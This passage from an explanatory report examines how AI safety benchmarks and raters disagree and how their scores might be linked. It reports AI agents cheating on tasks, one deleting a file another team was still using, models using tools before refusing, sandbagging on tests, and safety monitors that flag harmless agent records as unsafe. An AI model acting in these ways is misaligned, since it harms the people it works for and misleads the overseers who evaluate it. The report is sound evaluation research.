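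average correlation between pairs of rankings = (4W − 1) / 3

so a W of .10 corresponds to an average correlation of about −.20.

However, the AgentDojo scores may be reversed. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus a value that AgentDojo calls "security", which gave attackers a success rate of 1.00 against three of the strongest models. That is correct if "security" counts failed attacks, but if it counts successful ones, those three models resisted every attack. The second reading seems more plausible, but confirming it requires AgentDojo's definition of the field. The next table recalculates W under both readings, using the rounded scores of the 11 models with complete results and correcting for ties.

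| AgentDojo scores | W | Average correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | .19 | −.08 | .67 |
| Reversed | .56 | .41 | .01 |

The finding that the four benchmarks almost never agree therefore depends on what one field means. If the scores are reversed, the benchmarks agree moderately. Anyone citing the published W should check the field's definition first. InjecAgent adds little under either reading, because its scores barely varied between models and small errors could easily change the ranking.

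A separate audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found disagreement between benchmarks without relying on AgentDojo, which it ran on only five models. It compared 18 models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. InjecAgent scores varied widely this time, from .31 to .94. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, but on R-Judge it wrongly called 96% of the harmless records unsafe, more than any other model. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect low capability, since the benchmark measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and an agent that tries and fails also scores well. Li and colleagues cite a similar problem with web agents, whose security another benchmark's paper described as largely "security by incompetence".

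The audit also shows how easily a small sample can mislead. Across seven models, AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −.64 with the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model recognized as harmless, which looked like a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognizing harmless behavior. Across 18 models, the correlation was +.02. For unrelated rankings of n models, the correlation has a standard deviation of 1 / √(n − 1), or .41 for seven models, so −.64 was not strong evidence. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least .5 in either direction. The larger sample is not decisive either, because leaving out one developer's models gave correlations from −.22 to +.39, depending on the developer.

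R-Judge's main score has a further problem for an operator choosing a model to monitor its agents. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records caught). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a monitor that calls everything unsafe has a precision of .527 and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2 × .527 × 1 / (.527 + 1) = .690

A monitor that raises an alarm at every action beats five of the 21 models with valid results, but it would be useless to a bank.

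Benchmarks can agree when they test similar behavior. After adjusting for general knowledge, the audit found a correlation of .72 between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test, both of which measure compliance with harmful requests. The interval is wide, from .17 to .97, so the strength of the agreement is uncertain.

Benchmarks with realistic environments also tend to show higher rates of unsafe behavior than simpler benchmarks of similar risks, according to Li and colleagues. Only five of the 40 benchmarks they cataloged use live systems or isolated copies with real tools. A bank that tested its agent in a full copy of its payment system could therefore publish a worse score than a competitor that used a few simulated tools, even if the bank's agent were safer.

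### What model trackers tell an operator

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, rates model releases rather than the agents that operators build from them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's test of cheating, which spreads 25 scenarios over 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

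GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash most, at 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Google's Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) is uncertain, but its lead over Grok 4.7 (50.9%) is clear. The models ranked differently on prompt injection, where Google's newest models were among the strongest. So a bank whose agent reads customers' emails might reasonably choose a different model than a bank whose agent only works on internal code.

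The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1% on cheating, better than both Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Whitehead's headline that open models fared worst wasn't true of cheating.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) gives the main reason for an operator to care about these scores. In support, Faisal cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misalignment. A high score is therefore a reason to avoid a model or watch it closely. But an operator can't use the score to predict how often its own agent will cheat, because its environment may offer more or fewer shortcuts than the tracker's.

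Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, published an agent safety ranking two days later. The Chinese report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that Arena took 735 harmful requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to each of 15 open-weight models, in a sandbox with no internet access. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. A 15% score means something different in each ranking, because Gray Swan tested whether agents given ordinary tasks would cheat on their own initiative, while Arena tested whether agents would obey harmful requests.

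Arena also found that models sometimes acted before refusing, in 29.5% of cases according to 凤凰网科技. A grader that read only the final reply would have counted these as refusals, even though the agent had already used a tool. The Artificial Analysis index cites recent incidents in which models caused harm while pursuing a goal, but it scores only refusals and answers, so it can't detect this kind of failure.

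### Testing operators' own agents

To compare operators, someone has to test the agents they run. Gringras proposes replacing the single safety score with a table with one row for each safety property and one column for each deployment setup. Two operators of the same model could add a column for the model without a scaffold, which would show whether their tests are equally hard. Suppose the bare model breaks the rules in 4% of conversations on bank A's test and 12% on bank B's. Then B's test is harder, and the banks' reported rates of 2% and 6% would mean that each bank's setup halved the rate.

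This check works only if the scaffold doesn't interfere with the test. In Gringras's experiment, the bare models saw all the answer options, but the map-reduce scaffold removed most of them. Someone comparing the two columns would have blamed the scaffold for a problem that exists only in multiple-choice tests. A certifier could avoid some of these problems by running the same realistic scenarios on copies of both banks' systems, with each bank's permissions and approval steps in place, and reading a sample of the raw records.

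An insurer would also need to know how much each failure could cost. With the refund limits at the start of this section, the two banks would lose the same amount only if fraudsters tricked the second bank's agent one-hundredth as often as the first's.

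## How can ratings be put on one scale or averaged?

To put two raters' scores on one scale, researchers need something that both raters scored, such as the same AI systems or the same test prompts. Without that, they can't separate differences between the systems from differences between the raters. Averaging is a separate step, and it can rank systems wrongly even if every rater is consistent.

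### Four ways to connect two tests

Educational testers have studied this problem for decades. The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999), a report on whether American school tests could share a scale, describes four ways to link scores from different tests. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Link | What it requires | What the result allows | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
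| Equating | Two versions of one test with the same blueprint, difficulty, reliability, conditions and purpose | Using either score in place of the other | Two sets of prompts drawn from one pool, with the same grader |
| Calibration | A shared framework, though length and reliability may differ | Comparing scores that have different margins of error | A 40-prompt version of a 400-prompt test |
| Projection | One group that takes both tests, which may measure different things | Predicting one score from the other | Predicting jailbreak resistance from refusal rates |
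| Moderation | Only the two sets of scores, or experts' judgments of them | Very general comparisons | Treating the top tenth of two scorecards as equal |

Projection predicts a score on one test from a score on another. Unlike converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit and back, projecting a score onto another test and back generally doesn't return the original number. Suppose two tests correlate at .5. A system that scores two standard deviations above average on the first test has a predicted score one standard deviation above average on the second. Projecting back from that prediction gives a score only half a standard deviation above average on the first test.

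### One scale for American school tests

In 1997 President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests of reading and mathematics. Opponents suggested linking the tests that states and publishers already had, and Congress then asked the National Research Council whether one scale could connect those tests to each other and to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). The Council concluded that it was not feasible to put the full range of tests on a single scale or to report individual students' results on the NAEP scale. Linking fewer tests would not help much unless they were very similar.

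The Council accepted that statisticians could often calculate a conversion between tests. They could even write a formula linking a reading test to a mathematics test, but nobody could interpret the result. The Council worried that conversions between most tests would mislead people, and most of its reasons also apply to AI ratings.

| Problem | Evidence from school tests | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
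| Content | Two reading tests could cover different skills | Refusal benchmarks from different makers often rank models differently |
| Format and conditions | Small changes to NAEP's reading test together caused a large apparent fall in scores | Scaffolds, graders and the number of tries change safety scores |
| Margin of error | A weak student has a better chance of a high score on a less reliable test | A weak model has a better chance with an auditor that uses few prompts |
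| Differences between groups | North Carolina's link to NAEP was off by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups | A grader can be harsher toward one developer's models |
| Consequences | Scores in Kentucky and North Carolina rose more on the state's own test than on NAEP | Developers can train models on a test that affects sales |

Links worked better for averages than for individuals. In a 1998 study of four states, the 95% interval for a student's converted score was almost two standard deviations wide. A student with an average converted score could plausibly be anywhere from about the 16th to the 84th percentile. This matters for AI buyers because they choose individual systems.

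The best precedent for a successful link is the Anchor Test Study of the early 1970s, which connected eight reading tests closely enough to give comparable scores. It tested 200,000 students to set national norms, and 21 groups of about 5,000 students each took two tests. Even so, its results were obsolete by the time they were published. AI raters have only dozens of models to test, and developers replace those within months. However, raters can start a model afresh for each test, whereas a student who takes two tests may get tired or learn from the first.

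California later considered letting school districts choose from a list of linked tests, with financial rewards for high-scoring schools. Many people feared that districts would pick whichever test best fitted their curriculum, and the state eventually chose a single test. AI developers that choose their own auditors have a similar incentive.

### Linking through shared systems

In the earlier example, auditors A and B give a system with safety level s scores of 10 + 8s and 30 + 4s, respectively. A gave the safer system 38, and B gave the less safe one 42. Suppose both auditors also rate three other systems.

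| Shared system | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 38 |
| 2 | 34 | 42 |
| 3 | 42 | 46 |
| Average | 34 | 42 |
| Standard deviation | 8 | 4 |

Linear equating gives the two sets of scores the same average and standard deviation:

score on A's scale = 34 + (8 / 4) × (B's score − 42)

B's 42 becomes 34 on A's scale, so the system that A scored at 38 is correctly ahead.

One shared system would not have been enough. If the auditors had shared only system 3, which B scored four points higher, they would have subtracted four points from all of B's scores, and the two original systems would have tied at 38. Two shared systems let auditors estimate both the starting point and the slope, and a third provides a check. In practice, auditors would want many more because scores contain random error.

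The formula also has to hold for the systems whose ratings people want to convert. If all three shared systems were chatbots, the formula could be wrong for coding agents, and adding more chatbots would not reveal the error.

### Linking through shared items

Auditors that rate different systems can link their scores through shared prompts. Suppose each auditor fits a Rasch model, in which the log-odds that a system passes a prompt equal the system's level minus the prompt's difficulty. Each auditor sets the average level of its own systems to zero.

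| Shared prompt | Difficulty on A's scale | Difficulty on B's scale | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1.0 |

The prompts are the same, so they appear easier on B's scale because B's systems are safer by one unit on average. Adding 1 to the level of each B system puts it on A's scale. This works only if both auditors run and grade the shared prompts the same way. If B were more lenient on all three prompts, its systems would look safer than they are.

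### Forty anchor prompts in ten languages

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to languages. They tested 16 models from five developers at up to four randomness settings each, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 jailbreak prompts ten times in each of ten languages, for about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses.

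The researchers extended the two-parameter item response model:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]))

The last column of the table gives each term's meaning if raters took the place of languages.

| Term | Meaning in the study | Meaning with raters |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general safety | The same |
| δ | How much safer the model is in this language than in English | Special leniency toward this model by this rater |
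| β | The prompt's difficulty in English | Its difficulty under a reference rater |
| γ | Extra difficulty of the language as a whole | The rater's general severity |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | The rater's extra severity on this prompt |
| α | The prompt's discrimination | The same |

For example, if α is 1, θ is 2 and the other terms are zero, the model gives a safe answer 88% of the time. In a language with γ = 0.5, the rate falls to 82%. If the prompt is also especially difficult in that language, with τ = 1.5, the rate falls to 50%. τ measures this extra difficulty, which is called differential item functioning.

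The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore needed anchors, which are prompts they could assume behave the same way in every language.

The researchers kept prompts with safe-response rates between 5% and 95%, since prompts outside that range give little information. They then compared English with each of the other nine languages using Lord's chi-square, which measures how much a prompt's curve differs between two groups. The 40 prompts with the lowest average difference became the anchors. For these prompts, the researchers held τ close to zero rather than fixing it at zero.

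These anchors are only the best available. A common method, which repeatedly discards suspicious items, left no anchors. In a separate check, the anchors still showed nonuniform differential item functioning in an average of three of the nine languages, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates. In simulations where half the prompts were biased, about equally in both directions, only 4% of the chosen anchors were biased. When all the bias was in one direction, 60% were biased, which is worse than choosing at random.

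The study found one dominant factor, because models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others. The largest factor's eigenvalue, a measure of how much variation it explains, was 7.37 times the next largest, above the researchers' minimum ratio of 3. On a second set of prompts, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which the researchers call borderline.

This doesn't contradict the finding by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues that eight benchmarks had at least two factors. Those benchmarks included tests of truthfulness and of how models respond to harmless requests, while Zhang and colleagues used one set of mostly harmful prompts and one grader. The factor Zhang and colleagues found may largely reflect how strictly models refuse. GPT-5.2 judged 45 of the 315 prompts harmless or mostly harmless, and refusing those still counted as safe.

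### Models that were least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Based on earlier work, the researchers had expected models to be least safe in languages with little training text, such as Javanese and Swahili. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's English result involves far fewer unsafe answers, because only about 3% of its answers were unsafe overall.

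Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand some requests. They found signs of this in 2.2% of responses, too few to explain the gap. The result also held when they used only one setting per model, and six of the 16 models were least safe in English.

On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, but they were not the same ones as in the earlier result. Eight fewer Grok configurations showed this pattern, and eight GPT configurations showed it for the first time. This is good evidence that some models are less safe in English, but weaker evidence about which developers' models have the problem.

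Some prompts also changed meaning in translation, such as "hot-wire a car", which became warming up a car. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but the six severe mistranslations the researchers identified were among the prompts with extreme values. Raters could have the same problem if one of them rewrote a shared prompt or changed its instructions.

### Using the model for raters

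Applying this model to separate raters would be harder. One team ran every prompt on every configuration and used the same grader. Separate raters would also test under different conditions, so γ would combine a rater's severity with its choice of tools, number of tries and safeguards. Having the raters grade the same saved responses would isolate differences in grading.

A single severity term may not be enough even then. Zhang and colleagues had two other models regrade responses from three configurations.

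| Configuration | Unsafe according to GPT-5.2 | After switching to Claude 4.5 Sonnet | After switching to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 28–29% | +3.8 points | −1.1 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6–7% | +3.1 points | +1.3 points |
| DeepSeek | 3% | +0.8 points | −0.8 points |

Claude was stricter with all three configurations, by 0.18 for Grok, 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.24 for DeepSeek in the log-odds the model uses. Gemini was stricter than GPT-5.2 with one configuration and more lenient with the other two, so no single correction would fit it. The term δ accounts for this variation, and estimating it requires raters to score several of the same systems from each developer.

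A grader's severity can also depend on the question, so *Rating the Raters* (2026) adds a term for each combination of grader and item. In its study of hate speech, language models appeared to read severe items more literally than people did but to apply the overall label "hate speech" more broadly. An anchor question about the severe items would therefore give a poor correction for the overall label, and vice versa.

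Someone would also have to choose the reference rater. When Zhang and colleagues replaced English with other reference languages, the models' rankings still correlated at .88 on average, but the lists of the 100 most unusual prompts changed much more. Comparisons between raters might likewise rank systems more reliably than they identify which prompts a rater graded oddly.

The model was also less useful for developers missing from its data. When the researchers left out all of one developer's results, a simple lookup of how often other developers' AI models answered each prompt safely in each language predicted those results slightly better than the model did.

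### Whether close rankings survive a change of items

A common scale doesn't make small gaps meaningful. Zheng and Yang (2026) tested this in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, using five benchmarks that measure capability, not safety. They looked for items that favored one model family, such as Llama or Qwen, after adjusting for the models' abilities. They then kept the half of the items with the smallest family differences, while preserving each benchmark's mix of topics and difficulty. To avoid choosing items that suited the models being ranked, they selected items using models from one group of owners and ranked models from another group.

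The overall rankings barely changed. The table covers pairs of models from different families that were originally within one percentage point of each other. It compares the selected items with random selections of the same length and mix.

| Benchmark | Pairs that switched order with the selected items | With random items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
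| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, two models with close scores were nearly as likely to switch order as to keep it. No model family gained consistently across benchmarks, so subtracting a fixed bonus from one developer's models would not fix this.

The selected items may not give the fairer ranking, because an item that favors one family may measure something its models really do better. The researchers say their results don't justify removing such items. The size of the effect also depended on how they adjusted for ability. With another method, the excess over random items in the four affected benchmarks was 7.5 to 23.1 points rather than 16.9 to 28.6. Still, a gap of less than one point isn't a good reason for a buyer to choose between models from different families.

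### Epoch AI's scale for capabilities

The research group Epoch AI has built a working common scale for capability benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links 38 benchmarks through 179 AI models, each tested on at least four of them. The 1,324 scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The paper applies the two-parameter model to whole benchmarks, giving each its own difficulty and slope (discrimination).

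Epoch AI's current index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, with the scale fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 150 should therefore score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, so these different scores indicate the same capability.

The scale depends on several choices that would cause more problems in a safety rating. Epoch AI takes a model's best result across settings, which is reasonable for finding out what the model can do, but a safety rating that did the same would hide the settings in which the model is dangerous. The index also includes some scores reported by developers. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results, and uses its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the effect.

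The largest obstacle to putting ratings on one scale is the assumption that one number can describe each model. Ho and colleagues found that a single number predicted many benchmark scores well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on a benchmark involving images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single number with four skills. One number would fit safety ratings much worse, because there is a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

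### Averaging ratings from several raters

Suppose systems X and Y both have a true score of 50. Rater A adds 10 points to every score, B is accurate, and C subtracts 10.

| System | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, without C | 60 | 50 | – | 55 |
| Y, without A | – | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| X, with all three | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Y, with all three | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

X appears 10 points safer when the two systems are scored by different pairs of raters, but they correctly tie when all three raters score both. The missing ratings can be estimated here because B rated both systems. A scored X 10 points above B, and C scored Y 10 points below B, so adjusting for those gaps gives both systems 50.

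Having every rater score every system doesn't make the raters count equally. Suppose A's score is 10 + 8s, where s is jailbreak resistance, and B's is 30 + 4p, where p is privacy protection. Their average is

20 + 4s + 2p

A unit of jailbreak resistance therefore counts twice as much as a unit of privacy protection, even though the average weights the raters equally. A system with s = 5 and p = 2 scores 44, while one with s = 4 and p = 3.5 scores 43. If the two properties counted equally, the second system would score higher.

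Real graders can differ far more. In the earlier experiment where language models graded each other, Qwen's scores barely varied, so a simple average of Claude's and Qwen's scores would almost always follow Claude's ranking. Dividing each rater's scores by their standard deviation would give both the same spread, but it would magnify Qwen's random errors and make the result depend on which systems the raters happened to score.

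If the ratings measure different properties, their average is an index whose meaning depends on the weights. *aiXamine* (2026) makes this point about combined safety rankings, since a healthcare system and a coding assistant require different priorities. Suppose one model scores 90 on jailbreak resistance and 50 on privacy, and another scores 60 and 85. The first ranks higher only if jailbreak resistance has more than about 54% of the weight. Publishing that threshold would help buyers more than publishing only the winner.

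Adding ratings can also change the weights by accident. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones roughly doubles its influence on their scale. Likewise, averaging SaferAI's scores with the Future of Life Institute's grades for safety frameworks would count much of the same evidence twice.

### Correcting known grader errors

The earlier correction for a grader's known error rates works poorly when successful attacks are rare. Suppose a grader marks 2% of attacks as successful, and raters know it catches 76% of true successes. They check 200 safe replies by hand and find the grader wrongly flagged two, or 1%. The corrected rate is (2 − 1) / (76 − 1), or 1.3%. But two errors in 200 are consistent with a false-positive rate anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%, so the true success rate could be between zero and about 2.5%. With 20 errors in 2,000 replies, the range for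 the true success rate narrows to about 0.6% to 1.8%.

Using other language models to check the grader is cheaper than using people but can mislead. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) warns that model graders share training data and conventions, so shared errors can make them look more accurate than they are. Suppose the grader under test and a panel of other graders all miss the same 20 of 100 harmful replies, and the grader under test catches 76 of the other 80. Its true-positive rate is 76%, but it appears to be 95% when measured against the panel. Having people check a sample would avoid this if they apply the intended standard.

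### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes, fixed descriptions of sample cases, to see how people use a rating scale. People who rate AI could do the same with saved conversations or descriptions of fictional companies. For example, two auditors could compare how they use the scale by scoring the same three saved conversations before scoring one system each.

| Case | Auditor A | Auditor B |
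|---|---|---|
| Agent reveals a full customer record | 20 | 40 |
| Agent reveals part of a record | 40 | 60 |
| Agent protects the record but gives a confusing answer | 70 | 80 |
| The auditor's own client | 50 | 55 |

B's client has the higher score, but that score falls between those of the two conversations in which the agent leaks data. A's client scores between the partial leak and the confusing answer, so it is safer, judged by these cases.

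The comparison assumes that auditors understand the sample cases in the same way and judge real systems by the standard they apply to the samples. An auditor that wanted to please its clients could grade the samples strictly and its clients leniently. Mixing the samples with real responses, so that graders don't know which is which, would make this harder.

Vignettes also can't recover distinctions that a rater never made. The psychiatrist who gave nearly every reply a 2 for boundaries would probably give nearly every sample a 2 as well. And vignettes correct only for differences in grading. If auditor A attacks systems much harder than auditor B does, the two could grade every saved conversation identically and still publish very different scores. Running both auditors' full tests on the same system would reveal that difference.

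### What raters would have to share

Other researchers can do little with a rating published only as a total. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for publishing results on every item, which would let researchers look for prompts with odd results. To let others link their ratings, raters would also need to identify the shared items, report test conditions such as the number of tries, and give the grader's version and its error rates for each system. A scorecard's publisher could release each reviewer's grades without naming the reviewers.

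Raters also have to name the exact systems they tested. The UK institute published results for five models without naming them, so those results can't be used to link its tests to anyone else's. A name may not be enough, because a developer can change the model behind an online service. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed that item response models can help detect such changes, as well as simple cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms when it recognizes a test.

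Raters have good reasons to keep prompts private, and linking their ratings doesn't require them to publish every prompt. They could exchange a small set in confidence, or give an outside organization access to both tests. A small set can be enough to rank models on a single benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues found that fixed selections could reproduce rankings with 80% to 99.8% fewer items. But a developer can train on 40 prompts even more easily than on thousands.

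If the developers of B's systems trained them on prompt 3 of the three shared prompts above, and its difficulty on B's scale fell by two units, the average gap would rise from 1.0 to 1.67. Every one of B's systems would then look 0.67 units safer than it is, even on the private prompts. Auditors could spot the problem because the gap for prompt 3 would no longer match the other two. If the developers had trained on all three prompts equally, the gaps would still match and the error would be much harder to find.

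Raters can limit this by replacing some anchor prompts each year and testing the same models on both the old and new ones. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a way to add new prompts to an existing scale, which also helps when newer models fall outside the range the old anchors cover. The new prompts protect the scale only if raters test them before developers can train on them and enough of the old anchors are still sound to link the new prompts to the scale.
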